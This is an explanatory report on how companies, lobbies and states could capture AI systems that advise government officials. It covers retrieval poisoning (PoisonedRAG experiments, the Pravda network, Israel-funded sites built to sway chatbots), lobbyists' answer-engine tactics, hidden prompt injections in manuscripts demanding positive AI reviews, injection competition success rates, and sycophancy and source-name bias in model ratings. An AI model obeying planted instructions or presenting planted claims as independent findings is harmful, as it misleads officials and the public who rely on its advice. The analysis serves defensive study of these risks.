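# How interested parties could capture AI systems that advise public decisions

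## What is an AI policy adviser, and what would it mean to capture one?

An AI policy adviser is a language model, with the software around it, that officials use to research, summarise, compare or draft policy. A language model is a program that produces text from patterns in a vast amount of written language. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), a post on a British trade department's blog, gives roughly this explanation of ChatGPT and Claude. Some officials use a commercial chatbot in a browser, while others use an assistant that their department runs. In both cases the system has no formal power, and a person decides what to do with the summary or draft it produces.

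Public decisions make some people richer and others poorer, and those people have always tried to influence whoever advises the decision-maker. An interested party here is a company, lobby, vendor, state or officeholder that gains if a decision goes one way. It captures an adviser when it deliberately and repeatedly steers the advice or the decisions in its own favour and away from the public interest. The term comes from the study of regulators who end up serving the industries they oversee. Whether an interested party could capture software in the same way depends first on how the software produces its answers and who can influence that process.

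### How an answer comes about

Suppose a finance ministry must decide whether to exempt data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, from a tax on electricity. An official asks the ministry's AI assistant to summarise the evidence and draft a recommendation. Data-centre companies would benefit from the exemption, at the expense of whoever had to make up the lost revenue. Microsoft and Google sell AI assistants to governments and also own many data centres, so the assistant's supplier could be one of the companies that would benefit.

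The answer an official gets from an AI adviser depends first on the training data, the text from which the model learns before anyone uses it. The developer, the company that builds the model, collects an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the public web. It then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts that writing well. Whatever the model later produces from memory about data centres, jobs and power grids comes from this training. Anyone can add to the available text by publishing on the web, without asking permission, though the developer chooses what to keep. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with advanced models, ranks poisoned training data as the main method of attack. It lists states among the possible attackers, along with insiders, who already have the access that others would have to steal.

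A model fresh from this process is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, so the developer tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of example answers and on ratings of its output. Tuning also settles aspects of the model's manner that affect the substance of its answers, such as how readily it picks a side on a contested tax. Outsiders have little access at this stage, but the developer's staff and the contractors who write and rate the examples have plenty. Some developers publish their models for others to run and modify, which lets a department or a software firm do its own tuning. Switzerland's GovGPT, an assistant for federal officials, runs on one such model, Meta's LLaMA, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group with offices in Germany and Switzerland.

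The tuned model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the operator that users usually do not see. The operator is whoever runs the service for the officials, which may be the vendor, a contractor or the department itself, as when Lambert's department hosts its own models. A system prompt might tell the model to write in the format of a cabinet note, or tell it which institutes to trust on energy.

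In the next step, retrieval, the system searches the web or a document store and gives the model passages to answer from. For a question about this year's electricity tax, retrieval may matter more than training, because the training data stop at some date. Anyone with a web page can supply a passage, and often so can anyone who sends the ministry a document. Outsiders' documents already reach government systems in bulk. In 2024, the British defence ministry used AI to help analyse more than 8,000 responses to its Strategic Defence Review, totalling over 2.2 million words, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*.

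The official then adds the question, perhaps after talking to a minister or lobbyist who prefers certain wording. The model writes an answer, the operator's software may add links or filter the text, and the official edits the result and sends it to their superiors. The ministry, as the buyer, chose the supplier at the start, and its purchase terms help determine who may inspect or alter everything else.

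The table lists the openings. Every example in the last column is hypothetical.

| Step | Who can change it | How a party could enter the data-centre case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Any web publisher; the developer | A state that hosts data-centre companies publishes thousands of pages crediting exemptions with new jobs |
| Later tuning | The developer, its staff and contractors | A developer that owns data centres rewards answers that favour them |
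| System prompt | The developer or the operator | A contractor adds a line telling the model to rely on an institute that the industry funds |
| Retrieval | Any web publisher; anyone who submits a document; the operator | A trade association writes pages to match the searches that the assistant is likely to run |
| The question | The official, and whoever briefs the official | A minister who has promised the exemption asks only for the case in favour |
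| The answer | The operator; the buyer, through the contract | A vendor's software puts its preferred option first, under a contract that bars the ministry from checking why |

### What officials use these systems for

The largest survey of officials about AI is Britain's Civil Service People Survey of autumn 2025, which drew 343,961 responses. Of those respondents, 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton 2026, *People Survey 2025*). The share was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at least half at the Treasury, but 22% at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, which spend much of their time on individual cases. So the departments that write a lot of policy seem to be further ahead in using AI than those that process claims. But the question was about time saved, so an official who has AI tidy up meeting notes counts the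 same as one who asks it whether to exempt data centres. The figures are also more than a year old and probably low.

In the United States, 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to an Ernst & Young survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite. That figure doesn't separate policy work from other work. There is no comparable figure for Congress, but congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public, for background research, memo drafts and bill summaries, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary. The commentary argues that this routine work matters because when a staffer asks for policy options, one of them has to appear first, and a first draft influences even a person who revises it heavily.

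Departments report using AI for much the same tasks. Britain's culture department has used it to summarise large documents, extract key information and draft reports. It has also tested a language model on free-text responses to a public consultation, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found the results astonishing, down to the wording. He did not name the tool. Of the four countries, Switzerland is the hardest to find information about. AlgorithmWatch found repeated mentions of GovGPT in the Swiss press but none on official government websites.

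German ministries do publish some of their rules for using AI. The federal government runs a central AI platform, KIPITZ, in its own computing centres and sends no data from it to outside AI companies, according to its reply to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag's *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (2026). The finance ministry also lets staff use public AI services, mainly for research and translation, but they may use only publicly available data and may not log in. These limits are a sensible way to protect secrets, but they don't keep out skewed material. When staff research public questions with a public chatbot, a web publisher can hope to influence the answers they get.

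The best-known individual user is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* in December 2025 that he used chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts, often for one or two hours a day. He said he gives the chatbot his unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually for four or five rounds. When AlgorithmWatch then requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had so far used no AI chatbots as minister.

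The two statements can both be true if the hours were private, and the Left Party members who raised the matter in parliament do describe them as private use. But by then private and official use were becoming hard to separate. In June 2026 *Die Zeit* reported that at least one of the minister's speeches was wholly AI-generated, and a ministry spokesman confirmed that Wildberger uses AI as a working tool, in a dpa report that Bernama (2026) carried. When asked whether the minister had used chatbots for official purposes in any way, the government referred to its other answers, none of which gives a clear yes or no. It said that prompts are generally interim results of internal work and that it collects no data on how much time the ministry's leadership spends with chatbots. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how a digital minister's structured thinking could fall outside the job. That seems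 right, and it means that official records can omit chatbot use that bears on policy.

The evidence is thinnest on what officials type into AI systems. *New Scientist* obtained a list of seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. He asked, among other things, why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion means, and which podcasts he should appear on. The government refused later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch looked for comparable releases in Germany and Switzerland and found none.

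A department can also refuse to release chatbot logs because of the cost. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) to a request for ministers' logs estimated that merely confirming whether any existed would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. Some logs may not exist, since whether a British department keeps them depends on the technology, according to the government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that the defence ministry has no central record of such use and leaves staff to verify the output themselves.

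There is good evidence that officials use AI at scale and fair evidence that they use it for policy research and drafting, but almost nothing is public about the questions they ask. Anyone testing whether an AI adviser is biased on those questions has to guess what they are.

### What counts as capture

Most of the ways advice can go wrong are not capture. A case counts as capture only if it passes three tests.

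The advice must favour the interested party repeatedly. One answer in favour of the data-centre exemption is very weak evidence, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. An investigator would have to ask the question many times, in different words, and add related questions, such as whether to exempt steelworks. Support for the data-centre exemption would need explaining if the assistant did not support exemptions for other industries, but not if it favoured exemptions generally.

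To count as capture, the lean must also come from something the interested party did deliberately, rather than from a bias that happens to suit it. The party can act without an order from anyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that companies whose fortunes depend on a government learn to anticipate what it wants. A developer that shades its model's answers to win contracts is acting deliberately and for gain, so it is itself an interested party.

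Finally, the advice must depart from the public interest. This is the hardest condition to judge, because people disagree in good faith about who should pay for the electricity grid. A workable benchmark is the advice that a competent person with no stake would give, using the same evidence and pursuing the government's publicly declared aims. If that person would also recommend the exemption, a lobby that paid to have the assistant recommend it has behaved badly but has not captured the assistant. People can still argue about the benchmark, especially since lobbyists may have helped shape the declared aims, but it gives two people who disagree about the tax something they can both check.

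Secrecy is not one of the tests for capture. A hidden instruction in the system prompt to prefer the national statistics office is harmless. If a vendor announced in its terms of service that its assistant favours the vendor's own industry, and a careless ministry used it anyway for years, that would still be capture. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". That definition suits a security problem, but the vendor's assistant would meet it, because its bias is neither secret nor unauthorized. Secrecy does greatly affect whether anyone notices capture and what they can do about it.

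Open advocacy falls outside the definition for a different reason. When a data-centre association sends the ministry a submission under its own name, and the assistant summarises it as the association's view, this is ordinary lobbying, because the official knows whose view it is and can discount it accordingly. It becomes capture if the assistant repeatedly presents the association's claims as its own findings because the association arranged it.

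Honest error is the most common failure, and official guidance already warns about it. A model may invent a figure for the jobs that an exemption would create without any interested party influencing it. Serious errors can also arise this way. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs with some very odd numbers, and observers worked out a formula that would produce them. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, says that nobody can prove chatbots influenced the tariffs. If they did, a government would have taken crude advice from a machine, but that would not be capture without evidence that someone planted the formula for gain.

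Accidental bias is the easiest to confuse with capture, because it can repeatedly tilt advice in the same direction. AlgorithmWatch ran small-scale tests with prompts that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asks a model to answer emails about AI regulation from the offices of two German politicians, one centre-left and one centre-right. Both emails ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The model's reply to the first office described the evidence as favouring strong regulation, and its reply to the second described it as favouring caution, each with medium confidence. Each reply matched the office's own opinion. The emails also voiced opposite worries, so they differed in more than the politicians' names, and AlgorithmWatch stresses that the reversal did not happen in every test.

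Another test changed only the name of an argument's source. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The same argument scored 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, partly because the model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make such an argument. Nobody arranged this, so it fails the test of deliberate action, but anyone could exploit it. A data-centre lobby that knew of it would have good reason to pay a university institute for its study of the exemption and leave its own name off the cover. The lobby would not need to alter the model.

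## Can outsiders steer the advice by planting sources for it to find?

Retrieval poisoning means planting material where an AI adviser's search for passages will find it, in order to skew the answer. It is the easiest way to influence the adviser, because anyone can publish a web page without access to the ministry, the model or the vendor, and the page only has to turn up in that search. How well it works depends heavily on how many other pages deal with the same question.

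### How the system picks its sources

When an official asks whether exempting data centres from the electricity tax creates jobs, the system first turns the question into a search query. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which a program called an encoder converts the query into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. An encoder does the same for every text in the database, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The system then scores each text's similarity to the query, keeps the few with the highest scores, and pastes them into the model's input along with the question. The model combines these texts into an answer. Chatbots that search the web also rely on a search engine's ranking, which depends partly on things like a site's reputation.

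The model receives only the pages that the search system selects. Suppose the system selects five pages, and a data-centre lobby has planted three that exaggerate the number of jobs data centres create. A national question might have 1,000 relevant pages, including the lobby's three. If every page were equally likely to be selected, the chance of the model receiving at least one planted page would be about 5 × 3/1,000, or 1.5%.

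Now suppose the question is about one county, and only six relevant pages exist, three of them planted by the lobby. The top five results leave out only one page, so the model always receives at least two planted pages. Half the time it receives all three and only two others.

The equal chances in this example are unrealistic. A lobby can raise its pages' similarity scores by writing them to resemble the question it expects, so a large number of honest pages offers less protection. In an early experiment, Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the answer they had chosen for 97% of the questions. Across their tests more generally, the rate was about 90%. In the harder version of the task, the simulated attacker could not look at the database or try out any part of the system. The planted texts had to score highly enough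 for the system to retrieve them and then lead the model to the chosen answer.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, reports that PoisonedRAG succeeds only when the planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among those the system retrieves. So getting one page into the top five usually achieves little, at least with this method. *RevPRAG* (2024) tries to detect poisoning from the model's internal activity, which a ministry that rents a commercial chatbot generally can't inspect.

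The 97% figure doesn't apply to a real ministry. The experimenters put their texts straight into the database, whereas a lobby has to get a search engine to index its pages and rank them above established sites. They also used models that are now old, and questions with short factual answers, such as who runs OpenAI. A question about tax policy is different, and in one way easier to attack, because the lobby doesn't need the model to state a falsehood. It may only need the summary to mention the jobs before the lost revenue.

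### The Pravda network

A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages about it that a few planted ones can dominate. The county with six pages is an example. Researchers first used the idea to study search engines, and it is now central to a dispute about the best-known case of suspected retrieval poisoning.

The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It started in April 2022 and had grown by early 2025 to 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. By November 2025 it had about 182 domains across 74 countries, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

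Some researchers who looked at this output suspected LLM grooming, the mass publication of text aimed at language models rather than human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had encouraged the suspicion by telling a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan benefits if the work sounds powerful, so his remark is better evidence that he hoped to influence AI systems than that the work had done so.

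NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether chatbots repeat false claims from a Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots did so 33% of the time. The test covered 15 claims, according to Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*.

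A few weeks later, an academic audit by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different conclusion. The researchers tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern to allow for chance variation. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
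|---|---|---|
| When | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all from companies that NewsGuard also covered |
| Material | 15 false claims from the network | 13 prompts: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 5 matching obscure Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | No figure in the published summary | 8% (34 of 416) |
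| Can outsiders check the prompts? | Not the full set | Yes |

Alyukov and colleagues rightly criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters and for not publishing all of them. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation among the claims the chatbot repeated. That accusation is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate figure for debunked claims, but nobody can settle the point without seeing how NewsGuard classified each answer.

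The choice of prompts doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Each prompt in the academic audit produced 32 answers, so the five that came from NewsGuard produced 160. Even if all 21 bad answers came from those five prompts, the rate would be 13%, far below 33%. The rest of the difference could come from NewsGuard's other claims or from the six chatbots that the academics left out. The chatbots may also have improved, since their developers had nearly seven weeks between the two dates to deal with claims that had been widely reported.

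All 34 citations of Pravda came from narrow prompts. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14, and the prompts that matched obscure stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia produced 20. The three prompts on widely debunked claims produced 96 answers, none of which cited Pravda. If volume alone were enough to push Pravda into chatbots' answers, some of those 96 should have cited it too. In a smaller test that fits this pattern, Alena Radina, the UTS researcher, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine and got links to Reuters, *The Guardian* and the UN, but none to Pravda.

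So the evidence favours data voids as the explanation of when Pravda's pages surface, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources put out. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many voids without aiming at them. Three months after NewsGuard's audit, its co-author moved closer to the data-void explanation, writing about how propaganda exploits gaps in online information (Sadeghi 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). Neither audit could show whether Pravda's articles had also entered the models' training data, which is a separate route into their answers.

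Alyukov and colleagues conclude that most users are unlikely to run into this material, which seems right. But an AI policy adviser can do damage without endorsing a falsehood. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". A minister who reads in a briefing that the reports conflict may put off a decision, and that delay would often be enough for a propagandist.

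Planted material can also arrive through sites that people trust. Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda pages, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation by the disinformation research group DFRLab. A filter that blocked every Pravda domain would still let through the Wikipedia articles that cite those pages.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

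The Pravda network's purpose has to be inferred, but Israel's is documented, because American law requires firms that try to influence Americans on behalf of a foreign government to register and file their contracts. In September 2025, Clock Tower X registered to work for Israel. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed most of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Its contract promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel*. GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models. Parscale later confirmed to the Washington Examiner, for *Israel funds front websites*, that the sites were meant to influence chatbots.

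The first contract was worth $6 million. Clock Tower X had received over $15 million by the time of a later filing, which The Intercept described in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*. A payment schedule that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists another $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million. These last two totals add up to $46.5 million, the figure Drop Site News reported in *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza*.

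Much of the $46.5 million that Drop Site describes as a contract to influence chatbots went to other things. The June schedule lists every payment as "Digital Advertising". According to The Intercept, $6 million of the earlier money went to a company that runs mass text-messaging campaigns, and just under $5 million went to a firm that handled advertising, polling and consulting. The websites probably cost much less.

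The Washington Examiner counted 11 of these sites, each with its own name and purpose. Econora covers trade between Israel and the United States, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, so people may not be the intended readers.

Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up. The pages that did best cited solid sources, kept a factual tone and were tightly structured, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for Israel* (Shaw, 2026) found that within days of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026, the sites were publishing articles that said Iranians had celebrated the attacks. Officials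 need briefings most urgently in the first few days of a war, when there is a data void because journalists and researchers have not yet caught up.

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites, but would not give any data. Journalists' own tests have had mixed results:

| Who tested | Chatbots | Did they cite the sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | ChatGPT | No, even when the question used wording from one of the sites |
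| Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No |
| Drop Site News | Perplexity, Copilot | Yes |

Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether the United States would benefit from increasing military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites. A congressional staffer could ask the same question.

Still, this test doesn't fully support the claim in Drop Site's headline that the campaign is working. It shows that the site reached the model, but Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without it. To find out, someone would have to ask the question many times with Parscale's sites available and many times with them blocked, which none of the three outlets reported doing. The choice of chatbot seems to matter too. Copilot, which cited Parscale's sites, also produced nearly all the Pravda citations in the academic audit.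 But a government department's version of Copilot may search differently from the public one.

Each site has a line at the bottom stating that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". American law requires this label, and a reader who sees it can discount the page's claims. To check whether chatbots would pass the label on, Drop Site asked five of them for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

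That was an easy test, because the question named the site. An official who asks about military cooperation has never heard of Allyvia and has no reason to ask who pays for it. The Intercept points out that such a user would find the label disclosing this only by asking for sources, clicking through to the site and scrolling to the bottom of the page. The model may not receive the label either, since retrieval systems often pass on only part of a page, and the part that answers the question is unlikely to include the footer.

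Israel has since paid for a more intensive version of the same approach. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) reports that a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 "research papers" between 6 and 14 August 2026, with more than 560,000 words and no named researchers. Nearly every headline was a question that someone might type into a chatbot, a simple way to get a high similarity score. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of the articles through a detection tool, which classed everything but the bibliographies as AI-written. Invoices in the public filings total $1 million. Calcalist reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited Hanover articles in tests by Politico. The site therefore reached at least some answers very quickly.

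Parscale defends Clock Tower X by saying that none of this is hidden. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, since the filings are public and list the sites. He also argues that the sites correct false claims by Iran, and that making sure AI systems have accurate information is ethical. He is right about the filings. The Department of Justice register shows that the firm filed copies of its material every few days through the summer of 2026. Hanover's site now names the company responsible at the foot of every page, but according to Porath, it originally claimed to have no external funding.

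### The same methods for ordinary lobbyists

Companies and campaign groups can buy much the same service for domestic politics. The industry calls it answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation, and it consists of writing and placing content so that AI systems cite it. It grew out of search engine optimisation, the business of getting a page to the top of Google's results, but the client no longer needs anyone to click on the page.

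In *Own the AI Answer* (2025), Quorum, which sells software to lobbyists, imagines a busy legislative aide asking Perplexity about the local economic impact of a bill called HF-299. If Perplexity cites a coalition's own study as its source, Quorum tells its readers, "you control the narrative". It advises them to publish answers to the exact questions people will ask, add authors' credentials and primary data, and place op-eds in major newspapers. It also recommends answering questions on Reddit and keeping up a Wikipedia page on the organisation and on "key legislation".

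McGuireWoods Consulting, an American public affairs firm, makes a similar pitch. In *AI in Advocacy*, a set of slides from the firm, Canter calls AI search a "third front in the information war", after cable news and social media. Canter claims less for the technique than Quorum does, warning that "you can't feed it an answer" because the AI system draws on all the sources available. Canter advises clients to appear on many different sites and to get trusted ones to mention them, and rates one mention in a local paper above ten blog posts.

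These documents are sales material, so they are weak evidence that the methods work but better evidence of whom the industry hopes to reach. Quorum's example is well chosen, because officials' questions are often narrow. Thousands of pages discuss whether the United States should support Israel, but perhaps only a handful discuss what HF-299 would do to one district. If the coalition's study is one of five pages on the subject, the model will probably read it.

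Outsiders may be able to change a chatbot's recommendation by publishing a single web page. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that a chatbot recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. He published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, and the chatbot then favoured him, according to a *New York Times* report that The Straits Times carried as *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). This is one anecdote, and the chatbot might have changed its answer anyway. But few people write about state primaries, so a single new page should make a difference there. According to the same report, the company Caucus AI found that text newly added to Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer. An interested party could add a claim shortly before an official looks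 the subject up, and other editors might not have time to check it.

Canter's slides include what looks like a case of this reaching a government. Sangamon County, Illinois, set up a public information page about a data centre that the company CyrusOne wanted to build there. Canter says that the page's sources came from AI and that its source code shows AI-generated content "informing government decision-making". If Canter is right, this would be a rare documented link between a chatbot's choice of sources and a public decision.

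The visible text of Sangamon County's *Proposed CyrusOne Data Center* page doesn't confirm this. The page credits a source for each of its 35 answers, and none of those sources is an AI system, though someone at the county may well have used a chatbot to find links or tidy up the text.

Of the 35 answers on the page, 26 credit CyrusOne's own list of frequently asked questions, in whole or in part. Many of these are in the company's voice, so a county website tells residents "We selected this site specifically" because the grid had spare capacity. The page also assures them, on the company's word, that the data centre will not raise household electricity bills. There is no sign that CyrusOne needed a chatbot to put its case to the county. It had been in touch with county officials before their committees began to discuss zoning rules for data centres, according to emails that opponents of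 the project obtained and Illinois Times reported. The county approved the project in April 2026, as Raju wrote in the same paper.

### Where advocacy ends and poisoning begins

Writing for machines is not wrong in itself. Clear headings, original statistics and links to the text of a bill would improve most websites. Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, told Axios that the work is "less about changing the conversation" than about making facts eligible to be part of it. If a trade association writes a study with machines in mind, and the assistant attributes the study to the association, that is still open lobbying.

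It is better to draw the line at interested parties making their claims look as though they come from someone else than at falsehood. Much of the Pravda network's material is false, but a lobby could also skew an answer with pages that are entirely true, by filling a void with the facts that suit it. Quorum's advice to publish a study with its authors' credentials is on the right side of this line, but its advice to answer questions on Reddit is not if the people answering don't mention whom they work for.

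By this standard, the worst feature of Parscale's network is that it has 11 sites. A single site that openly argued Israel's case would give a model one interested source, whereas 11 sites with different names and specialisms can give it several that agree and appear independent. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the number of agreeing passages decided the outcome. A careful person could work out from the label at the bottom of each page that the sites all have the same funder, but a model that receives three passages without their footers can't do so unless it already has information about the sites.

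Parscale's defence therefore answers the charge of secrecy but not the charge of poisoning. He disclosed the work to the Justice Department and to anyone who visits the sites, but hardly anyone visits them, and the contract paid for results in conversations where the label often doesn't appear. He isn't solely to blame for the missing label, since Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini passed on the Israeli connection when a user named the site, and Perplexity and Microsoft could presumably have done the same.

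The Sangamon County case is harder to classify because nobody seems to have hidden anything. CyrusOne published its answers under its own name, and the county copied them and credited the company. But the answers are now on a government website, which a search engine is likely to rank above a developer's. If an official in the next county asks an AI adviser whether a data centre will raise household bills, the adviser could say no and cite Sangamon County's government as the source.

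## Can the documents and questions put to the system tilt its answer?

A planted web page can affect the answer only if the search step picks it, but a document sent to the ministry doesn't depend on search because an official gives it to the model. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes officials pasting a consultation response into a chat window, or using a script to run a whole archive through a commercial model. Emails, trade associations' briefs and the official's own question also reach the model directly.

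Documents and questions can tilt the system's answer in three ways. A document can contain an instruction that the model obeys instead of treating it as material to read, which is called prompt injection. A document can also persuade the model through framing, claimed authority or repetition. Finally, the wording of an official's question can reveal which answer the official would welcome, which can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want.

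### Instructions hidden in documents

The software joins the system prompt, the official's question and any attached submission into one long sequence of text, with markers between the parts, and the model produces its answer from the whole sequence. An ordinary database keeps a customer's name in a field that it never runs as a command, but a language model has no such barrier between data and instructions. Developers train it to follow the user and not the attachment, but it learns this from examples, and an unusual document can still get it to follow the attachment.

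Government documents are full of requests, which makes it harder for the model to tell from context which are meant for the minister and which are meant for itself. When a data-centre association writes to ask for the tax exemption, a good summary should report that request. The sender can also hide an instruction in the page so that the software reads it but a person doesn't see it.

Some researchers have already tried to tilt AI reviews of their papers by hiding instructions in the text. Journals ask outside experts to review a paper before publishing it, and some reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts in a public repository contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Some of the instructions simply demanded a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the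 evaluation.

It is less clear that the trick worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of these instructions and found that the model still listed the paper's weaknesses, despite being told to leave them out. The review was positive with or without the hidden text. So the 18 papers are good evidence that people with a stake in a decision will try this, but weak evidence that they succeed. There may have been more than 18, since an author could add the text for the review and delete it before publication.

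*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that produced the largest measurement of attack success rates. Its 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% (8,648) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out a harmful action and passed a test of concealment. In a newer test, *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were judged compromised, or 15.4% by a second method, though the models tested included small and old ones such as GPT-4o-mini.

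A lobby can rehearse on the public version of a chatbot and submit only the wording that worked, so it doesn't need most of its attempts to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But the ministry's version may have a different system prompt, and a lobby would not see the full conversation, as the competitors could.

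The competition also did not measure slanted advice. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers later rounds up to August 2026, lists the harms participants tried to cause, such as leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. Getting a summary to mention jobs before lost revenue is a much smaller change, which might be easier to bring about and would certainly be harder to score.

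Hidden instructions are much riskier for an interested party than persuasion. The text sits in a file that the party submitted, often under its own name, and anyone who finds it has proof of bad faith.

### Arguments and the names attached to them

Models seem less likely to endorse messages that use crude rhetoric. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, gave six small open models thousands of tweets about the war in Ukraine and asked them to rate how likely they were to endorse each one, from 1 to 5. When the models played a typical social media user, tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear averaged about 2.1, compared with 2.9 for other tweets. When told to play a right-leaning user, the models gave both kinds an average of 3.4. The persona mattered more than the rhetoric, and whoever writes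 the system prompt or the question can set the persona.

This is weak evidence about well-written briefs, which contain no slogans. A brief is one-sided mainly in what it leaves out, and a model that receives only that brief can compare it only with what it learned in training. The retrieval experiments suggest that several briefs making the same claim would sway the model's answer more than one would.

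The name on a document can also change how a model rates the argument in it. In AlgorithmWatch's nuclear-power test, a campaign group's name lowered the score. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes the method for such tests. Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch study, ran 26 evaluations in which one model presented a short policy argument to another and asked for a rating between 0 and 1. The first model then presented the same text again in the same conversation, usually under a series of different names.

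In eight of the 26 runs the rating never changed. Where it did, the model gave the same kind of reason for lowering a rating as for raising one. An argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing dropped from 0.65 to 0.60 under a Social Democrat's name, because it didn't fit the party's usual position. An argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because it didn't fit his. Each conversation went through the names in turn, so the model may have reacted to the contrast between them. Loi treats these runs as a source of hypotheses, not as a measurement.

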